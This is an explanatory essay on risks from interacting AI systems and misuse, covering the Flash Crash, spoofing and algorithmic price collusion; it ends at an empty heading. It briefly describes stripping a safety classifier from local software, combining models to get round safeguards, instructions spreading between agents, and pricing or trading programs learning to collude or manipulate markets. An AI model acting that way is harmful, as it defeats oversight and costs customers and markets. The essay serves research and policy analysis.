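# Catastrophic risks from interacting AI systems and from deliberate misuse: cases, comparison and responses

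## Two ways AI could cause a catastrophe: interaction and misuse

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause very large harm in two ways. Interaction risk is the risk of large, unintended harm from the way several AI systems affect one another. Their combination may cause damage even if each system works roughly as its designers meant it to. Deliberate misuse is the use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. In this case too, the system may work as designed.

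AI agents make both problems worse. An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. As companies deploy more agents, those agents will affect one another more often. A wrongdoer can also hand an agent work that would otherwise take time and skill.

Much research on extreme risks from AI concerns misalignment, in which a single system's goals differ from those of the people who built it. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023), two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that this focus is too narrow, because systems that do what their owners want can still cause great damage when they interact or when people misuse them.

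Critch and Russell use "societal-scale" harm to mean harm to an entire society rather than to individuals. They cite examples from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as damage to the financial system or the global supply chain, and add that harm to individuals also counts if it is widespread enough. They do not define "catastrophic". They use the word in connection with a 2023 statement by leading scientists and executives that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but they do not say how many deaths or how much financial loss would make a harm catastrophic. Most real incidents have been small, so they are better evidence of how harm happens than of how large it could be. It is unclear how much damage the same mechanisms could do with more systems, or more capable ones.

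### The price of a book about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. The book, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, was out of print, but Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy. The biologist Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, tracked both prices daily and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

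Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to make its copy the cheapest new one. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book, relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and charged more to cover buying a copy elsewhere and sending it on. Each rule makes commercial sense on its own.

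Together, the two pricing rules multiply bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each round, so it doubles about every 2.9 rounds. Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 early on, and applying eight more rounds to that figure gives a price within $50 of the peak. A smaller markup would also have sent the price up without limit, though more slowly, as long as it was above about 0.17 per cent, enough to cancel profnath's discount.

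Prices peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Neither program had a price ceiling. Even a simple circuit breaker (a rule or device that automatically stops activity when a measurement passes a limit) could have stopped the climb at a few hundred dollars. Nine years later, Fortune (2020) still listed competing pricing programs among the likely reasons for absurd prices in online shops.

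In an example from Critch and Russell, a person reprograms a delivery drone to carry explosives. This also does harm through software, but the person intends the harm. The two kinds of risk can overlap even in a case as trivial as the book. Eisen and his colleagues began thinking about how to exploit sellers whose next price they could predict to five digits.

### Who is accountable: the decision tree

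Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they intended the harm. Their method comes from fault tree analysis in safety engineering, where engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and split the possible causes with one test after another, so that the end points cover every case. They admit that covering every case doesn't make a classification useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but explain nothing. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

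The tree starts from an AI technology that causes harm at a societal scale. Five questions follow.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If there is none, the harm belongs to Type 1, diffusion of responsibility: no single person or organisation is accountable for a harm that many contributed to.
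2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If they did not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". Examples are a leak from a laboratory, or a research prototype that somebody puts to an unforeseen use.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If they expected a large impact but no such risk, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". A popular product might create problems for everyone and partly solve them only for its own users.
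4. Did they intend the technology to harm anyone? Creators who foresaw the harm, did not want it, and let it happen in pursuit of profit or influence fall under Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were the creators primarily state actors? Where harm was the purpose, private creators such as terrorists come under Type 5, criminal weaponization, and governments under Type 6, state weaponization, which includes war and law enforcement.

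Type 1 has to come first because Types 2 to 6 all depend on what the creators expected or wanted. When different people build many systems for different purposes, there is no single creator whose intentions could settle the question. Critch and Russell fault an earlier taxonomy, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for overlooking this, and they describe Type 1 as a hedge against gaps in the other five. Their real-life example is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs from a variety of companies briefly took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares. The book-price loop is a smaller example, since each seller was responsible for one pricing rule but neither was responsible for what the two rules did together. However, a category that includes whatever the others miss is bound to contain different kinds of cases, and knowing that nobody is primarily accountable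 does not explain how the harm came about.

Most interaction risk falls under Type 1, but some can come from a single company that releases a million copies of one program. Critch and Russell give the example of a bot that persuades someone to take a lunch break in Central Park. One person would have a pleasant walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park becomes terribly crowded. Because one company created all the copies, the harm counts as bigger or worse than expected instead of Type 1.

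Deliberate misuse fits the tree less neatly than the names of Types 5 and 6 suggest, because all five questions are about the people who created the technology. If a criminal uses a company's chatbot for fraud, the criminal did not create it and the company meant no harm, so on a strict reading the crime falls under Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company foresaw. Yet Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 is about technology that falls into the wrong hands. It is simpler to classify cases by the user's purpose and consider the developer's foresight separately.

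The paper includes seven short fictional stories for Types 1 to 4, one of them about an economy of automated companies that people cannot stop. It includes none for criminal or state weaponization, explaining that criminal harm is not difficult to envision. That is fair, but a story would have had to deal with the harder question of how much the AI adds. This is usually called uplift, which means how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools available without it. We learn little about the risk from AI from a criminal who would have succeeded without it.

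Critch and Russell give a technical example instead of a story. A company wants to release a program that describes photographs in words, but doesn't want strangers to use it to target or study individuals. It adds a second, simpler program that checks each picture and refuses the unacceptable ones. This is an early version of what developers now call a safety classifier, a separate program that checks a model's requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Critch and Russell point out that anyone who has the software on their own machine may be able to take it apart and run the describer without the check. They suggest cryptographic scrambling as a remedy, though the known methods were too inefficient for practical use.

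Open-weight models have the same weakness. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run and alter the model outside the developer's control. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also use trusted access, giving the most dangerous abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. None of these measures does much against a state with strong laboratories of its own. For that case, Critch and Russell turn to diplomacy and suggest, as a long shot, that AI might help broker peace treaties.

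### Accidents, misuse and structure

An older division sorts AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this the prevailing approach and argued that it misses a great deal. They describe misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user acts with malice. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at how technology shapes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology.

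Their example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a plain accident. Better engineers might have helped, but so might less pressure on them.

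Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by asking what would have had to change to avoid the harm. For misuse, the answer is a malicious person's motives or access, and for an accident it is an engineer's care or competence. Structure matters most when the risk would stay about the same even if any one party behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

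By this test, the book-price loop is less structural than it looks, because either seller could have ended it alone, as one did on 19 April. In a market with thousands of programs, correcting any single program may change nothing, so a remedy has to reach many owners at once.

Interaction risk is also narrower than structural risk. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could improve data analysis enough for one nuclear power to track another's hidden missiles and submarines. The threatened state might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of war, even though the war need not involve any AI systems, let alone two that affect each other.

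The boundaries are soft, as Jess Whittlestone and her co-author acknowledge in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on this work. The terms also imply judgements about blame. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents but still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. "Interaction risk" can be misread in the same way, but harm that nobody intended may still result from someone's carelessness.

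### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines how groups of AI systems go wrong, starting from what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. It leaves out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues tested it with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, that had to make way for emergency vehicles in simulated traffic. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each convention is sound by itself, but the models failed in 31 of 40 simulations after this training, compared with 2 of 40 without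 it.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. The term covers any outcome that could be improved for at least one party without making another worse off. This includes the book-price loop, since both sellers would have done better at a price that buyers might pay, and the ruin of a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers had 15 language models manage simulated fishing grounds, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases.

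Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, such as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. This can happen without their developers planning it, because a program may learn that colluding is profitable.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want. More capable agents may make those failures worse. The driving experiment used old and rather weak models, so it is poor evidence about the future, and the problem of shared resources deserves more attention.

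Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of these failures. They say the list is incomplete and some of the factors overlap.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A buyer cannot trust the seller's word about a used car, so a good car goes unsold |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again; correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
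| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favour unwanted traits | Over generations of a repeated cooperation game, GPT-4 agents cooperated less and less, from about 70% at the start |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to one another enter feedback loops | The Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can withdraw | The Soviet Perimeter system, meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was out of action |
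| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a whole with new goals or abilities | A user gets round safeguards by combining several models that are each safe alone |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents offer attackers new routes | A malicious instruction copies itself from agent to agent |

The last two examples involve someone with bad intentions. Hammond and colleagues do not classify risks by intention, and their scheme shows that people can also misuse AI through interactions among agents.

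In a cascade, one system's failure or reaction sets off the next, as when a blackout spreads through a power grid. In a correlated failure, several systems fail at once and in the same way because they share a model, data or a supplier. Hammond and colleagues think correlated failures will probably become more common, since only well-resourced firms can build the leading models and many agents may run on the same few. Isolating a faulty system can stop a cascade but doesn't help against a correlated failure, and a backup that runs on the same model will fail along with the original.

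It is hard to assign legal liability for such harms. Liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. There is little case law on what people should expect of AI agents, so the question is unsettled. Experience with agents would help settle it, which is one argument for incident reporting, the duty or practice of telling an authority about serious failures so that others can learn from them. Hammond and colleagues warn that private developers may invest too little in the tools that incident reporting requires.

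## The Flash Crash of 2010: trading programs that amplified each other

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and most recovered within half an hour. No economic news explained the pattern. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated together. Their joint staff report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, traced the crash to a large automated sale and the way other traders' programs responded to it.

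The contracts sold were E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. With an E-mini, an investor gains or loses money as the index moves, without owning any of the shares. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000, and all of them traded on one electronic exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held.

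The firm used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Selling in proportion to volume normally keeps a big order from swamping the market, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

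The high-frequency traders soon had all the contracts they were willing to hold and began selling them to one another, so volume soared although hardly anyone was buying to keep. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the CFTC and SEC.

This mattered because the pace of the big sale depended on trading volume. Suppose each contract the program sold was traded n times, counting the original sale, before it reached someone who kept it. Those trades would raise the program's sales in the next minute by 0.09n contracts, which would lead to still more trades. As long as 0.09n is less than 1, each contract sold leads to 1/(1 − 0.09n) contracts of selling in total. With five trades per contract, this loop nearly doubles the selling. With twelve, the selling grows every minute until the order runs out.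 The real n must have varied from second to second, so this only illustrates how the rule could make the program sell faster in response to other programs' trades.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard on the exchange, halted E-mini trading for five seconds.

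*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains how this circuit breaker works. Many investors leave "stop" orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and start a cascade. The exchange's system pauses trading if it calculates that waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order goes through. An auction then sets a new starting price. On 6 May the price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and began to climb soon afterwards.

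### Shares at a penny

The halt applied to futures but not to individual shares, some of which kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Many trading firms had their own automatic limits, which paused their programs when prices moved too far or data looked wrong. Each pause protected the firm that had set it, but so many firms withdrew at once that buyers became scarce.

Some of the remaining offers to buy were placeholders, not meant to attract a sale. Firms that had to quote prices at all times could satisfy the requirement with an offer to buy at, for example, one cent. Once the serious offers were gone, orders to sell at any price traded against the placeholders. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) recorded that shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, sold for one cent.

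Such trades were a small part of the total. About two billion shares were traded in 20 minutes, over 98 per cent of them at prices within 10 per cent of the 2:40 level, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, an account by the US securities industry's trade association. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were at prices at least 60 per cent away from that level. Many of the sellers were ordinary savers with stop orders. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price fell short of the 60 per cent cutoff and bore the loss.

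### Was it a trillion dollars?

Critch and Russell put the loss at more than a trillion dollars, SIFMA at around a trillion, and UC Santa Cruz (2016), in a news item about research by two of its professors, at nearly a trillion. The choice of starting point makes a bigger difference than any of these words. An SEC presentation from later that month gave the falls measured from the previous day's close:

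| Time on 6 May | S&P 500 | Dow Jones | E-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.78% | −1.51% | −1.78% |
| 2:40 p.m. | −4.35% | −3.91% | −4.43% |
| Low, 2:45 to 2:47 p.m. | −8.58% | −9.16% | −9.18% |
| 3:00 p.m. | −4.90% | −5.00% | −5.12% |
| 4:00 p.m. (close) | −3.30% | −3.26% | −3.48% |

A fall of 8.58 per cent equals a trillion dollars if the market was worth about $11.7 trillion the day before. The companies in the S&P 500 were together worth somewhat less than that and all US shares somewhat more, so the loss can be described as nearly a trillion dollars or more than a trillion, depending on which shares are counted. But about half of the fall had happened by 2:40. The sudden plunge afterwards was roughly half a trillion dollars of the loss, and the market regained about that much by 3:00.

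The other famous number, a 1,000-point fall in the Dow Jones index, also includes losses from before the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, write that the index lost approximately 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, but that is close to its whole fall since the previous day. A fair summary is that US shares were, at worst, about a trillion dollars below the previous close, and that about half of that loss came from the crash itself and lasted a few minutes. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom and whose trades were not cancelled.

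### Why ordinary rules failed together

Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, made by more than 15,000 accounts. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On all four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, far fewer than the 75,000 contracts in the 6 May sell order.

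The high-frequency traders also did not behave unusually as prices fell. The researchers measured how these traders' holdings changed, second by second, as the price moved, and found no significant difference between the fall and the previous three days. The slower market makers' pattern did change. So the most active programs seem to have traded as usual in conditions where their usual trading could not absorb the selling. A small limit on holdings protects a firm from ruin, and a volume target spares a fund manager from watching the price. But when buyers were scarce, the limit led traders to turn one large sale into a rush of small ones, and the program with the volume target sold more because the rush raised trading volume.

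In a 2014 draft, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. On the three days before the crash, these traders normally made about 34 per cent of the sales that took up a waiting offer to buy, but their share rose to 55 per cent in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. They took the last offers at the higher price and left slower traders with the next price down. They behaved in much the same way on 6 May, and shortly before the halt they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further.

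Waddell & Reed disputed its role in the crash. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said that the E-mini had rallied during its trade. This is a weak defence, because the program was still selling after the halt, when the price was rising, and the rally is little evidence of what happened in the 13 minutes before the halt. The firm argued more convincingly that its order was only about 1 per cent of the day's volume. Firms like it may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. This order was dangerous because the market had few buyers at the time.

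Researchers still disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a seller of market data, argued that it never sent orders that would execute at once, which would mean it waited for buyers to accept its prices. But Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of its orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down that day. If so, arbitrageurs would have been less able to move selling pressure between markets, which would have worsened the lack of buyers in futures.

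### Navinder Sarao and the false orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, at the request of the United States. In its complaint, the CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. One of his programs typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each a price step above the one before. The orders made it look as if heavy selling was coming, and Sarao could profit when others lowered their prices in response.

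The deception was a deliberate misuse of a trading program, and it depended on other people's programs reacting to it. The exchange publishes the size of waiting orders at ten price levels on either side of the last trade, which programs can use to predict where the price is going. It does not publish who placed the orders, so other traders could not see that they came from one man.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. A settlement with the CFTC called for him to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading for life. The case covered tens of thousands of attempted manipulations over five years and successful manipulation on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*. He had spent four months in jail in London, and in January 2020 a judge in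 Chicago gave him a year of home detention instead of more prison because of his "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had taught investigators to recognise spoofing and helped them reprogram their detection software. By then, prosecutors had charged more than a dozen other people, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

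Sarao's guilt does not settle how much he contributed to the crash. The CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* claims that his orders "contributed to" an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which in turn "contributed to" the market conditions that led to the crash. A comment in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* objected that everyone in a market contributes to one side of the orders or the other. It is harder to show that the crash would have been milder without his orders than to show that they contributed to it.

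According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich and colleagues blamed the crash on the state of the market and a large sell order carried out "in a particularly dislocating manner". They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. IHS Markit's opinion piece *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* compared him to a looter during a blackout, who makes matters worse and deserves punishment but did not cause the blackout.

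Sarao's record supports the doubters. If he tried to manipulate the market tens of thousands of times and it crashed like this once, spoofing alone was not enough. But Waddell & Reed's order alone was not enough either, since similar orders usually pass without harm. Sarao's false orders may still have driven away some of the last buyers. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues cannot rule this out, because its data contain only completed trades and a spoofer cancels orders before they are filled. The evidence is enough to reject Sarao as the sole cause, but not to determine how much he contributed.

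### The repairs

Regulators acted before they had settled the question of blame. Within weeks, exchanges began to pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013 a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced these pauses. It sets a moving price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. No trade can take place outside the band, so a sale of Accenture at one cent would be impossible. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

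Regulators also tightened the halt for the entire stock market. In 2010 the lowest trigger was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones, which was down 9.16 per cent at its lowest point on 6 May. The trigger is now a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500, so a repeat of that day would stop all share trading for 15 minutes. The SEC also banned placeholder quotes.

Another SEC rule from 2010 requires brokers to run automatic checks before a customer's order reaches an exchange. The checks block orders that exceed the customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. They are better suited to stopping a typing error or a runaway program than to preventing an event like the Flash Crash, because Waddell & Reed could afford its order and meant to place it. A check on one customer's order cannot easily show how the order will affect a market full of other programs.

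Investigators had to work from records scattered among exchanges and brokers. The joint report came out nearly five months after the crash, and Sarao was not arrested for almost five years. In 2012 the SEC ordered a consolidated audit trail, a shared record of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options. Cancellations matter most for catching spoofers. But brokers only began reporting to it in 2020, and it leaves out futures, the market where both the big sale and Sarao's false orders took place.

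### August 2015: the halts cause trouble of their own

The new halts faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need current prices for the shares in the basket. On 24 August many shares opened late or were halted, so arbitrageurs could not tell what a fund was worth or safely offset a purchase, and many held back. Some funds then fell far below the value of their baskets and hit their own price bands, which triggered more halts. The price could hit a band again after trading resumed, and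 some funds were halted several times, including while their prices were recovering.

Each halt followed its rule, just as the trading programs had followed theirs in 2010. The rule treated a fund like a single share, although a fund's price can depend on hundreds of shares. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share or fund after a halt, to give the price more room to adjust. Circuit breakers for AI agents carry a similar risk, because stopping one part of a connected system can deprive the other parts of information they need.

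The repairs to the stock market also left other markets unprotected. On 15 October 2014, prices of US government bonds swung sharply within minutes, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal" in automated markets.

### When trading agents think alike

The damage in 2010 came from programs with different rules, but financial authorities now also worry about AI systems that are too similar. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms using similar models and data could take the same positions and then sell together under stress, a correlated failure. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model might manipulate the market, as Sarao did, without anyone instructing it to.

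In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, pointed out that firms rely on a small number of AI suppliers and that authorities have little data for tracking this reliance. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI.

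None of these warnings rests on a crash that AI agents have caused. The pause on 6 May worked because buyers came back when trading resumed, but a pause may bring in few buyers if most traders rely on the same model and its output still favours selling. A useful stress test would have to run many firms' agents together, because testing each firm's program on its own would probably have found little wrong before 6 May 2010.

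## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Pricing programs can do harm that is much harder to notice than the Flash Crash, when traders could see within minutes that something had gone wrong. If two competing shops let programs that learn from experience set their prices, both may end up charging more than they would under ordinary competition, even though neither program has malfunctioned and the owners have not communicated. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

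### How two programs learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two firms selling similar products. Each firm sets its price with a program that uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table that estimates the future profit from charging each possible price in each situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so with 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table.

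After each period, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The last term lets a program learn from its rival's reactions. A price cut that earns a high profit now but leads to low profits later gets a low score.

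The programs chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less. They could not communicate, and they had no information about demand and no instruction to collude.

Each unit cost 1 to supply. Under ordinary competition both firms would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. The programs usually settled in between, often at 1.78. According to the demand formula in the paper, each firm earns about 0.32 per period at 1.78. If one program cuts its price to 1.62, it earns about 0.35 in that period, but the rival typically responds by dropping to about 1.54. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.25. The cut therefore gains the firm 0.03 once and loses it 0.07 in the next period. Further losses follow until prices recover, usually within five to seven periods.

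After a rival has repeatedly punished its price cuts, a pricing program learns to give cuts a low score and high prices a high one. It can learn this only late in training. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a rival that sets prices at random, as it does early on, cannot punish undercutting, so the program has no reason to avoid it. Once both programs have nearly stopped experimenting, prices stay where they are.

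Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and measured profit on a scale from 0 per cent (ordinary competition) to 100 per cent (monopoly). Depending on the learning settings, the programs reached 70 to 90 per cent. The average in the main experiment was 85 per cent, falling to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to the future. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one period, the price cut lost that program money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases.

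The main weakness is how slowly the programs learn. With middling settings they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in advance, but the training doesn't transfer well to new opponents. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, though it then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, but they did so only in some runs.

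### Does the threat of a price war keep prices up?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market. They confirmed the high prices and found that a one-period price cut is usually unprofitable, but they dispute that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

With learning switched off, one program in each pair was forced to raise its price instead of cutting it. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival lowered its price, just as it would after an undercut. A higher price helps the rival, so it would be odd for the rival to punish it. In about nine out of ten pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence of a strategy for punishing cuts.

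Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each program's partner, allowing for the partner's reactions. On average, this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the program's own behaviour. Undercutting could therefore be profitable if done in the right way, but the programs had stopped experimenting before they found that way.

In the original study, both programs were playing their best response in about half the sessions, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair. They think the earlier check considered only single-step changes. Training may also matter. When they ended training by the original study's rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent, but they tested only five pairs this way. Real deterrence may still arise with other algorithms, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports programs that do learn best responses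 to each other.

The collusion depends on the two programs having trained together. On a price scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the programs with unfamiliar opponents, with learning off, the average fell to 0.13. A regulator who tested one program against an unfamiliar opponent would therefore see little of the collusion.

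It is less clear how much collusion would remain if a shop had many more prices to choose from. With 100 possible prices, the same researchers found a collusion level of only 0.24, whereas Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms still earned 70 per cent of the possible extra profit.

### German petrol stations

Firms rarely reveal how their pricing software works. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. Such algorithms could therefore collude outside the laboratory, but finding out whether they do requires market data.

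German petrol stations are useful to study because the government publishes their prices and pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same main title. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price and in how it responded to rivals, crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them around the summer of 2017.

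Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't, such as by having more ambitious managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They estimated that the software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average.

Margins did not rise at stations without a local rival. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent relative to markets where none had. (An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors gave lower figures of 9 per cent on average and 28 per cent in two-station markets.) If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too. Where all stations had adopted it, they also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no more likely to follow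 a price rise.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but some supposed adopters may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, and the prediction from brands would be misleading if headquarters had changed something else at the same time. The researchers also could not see which supplier's software a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so neighbouring stations may have been running the same program rather than two independent programs that learned to keep prices high.

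### Language models as price setters

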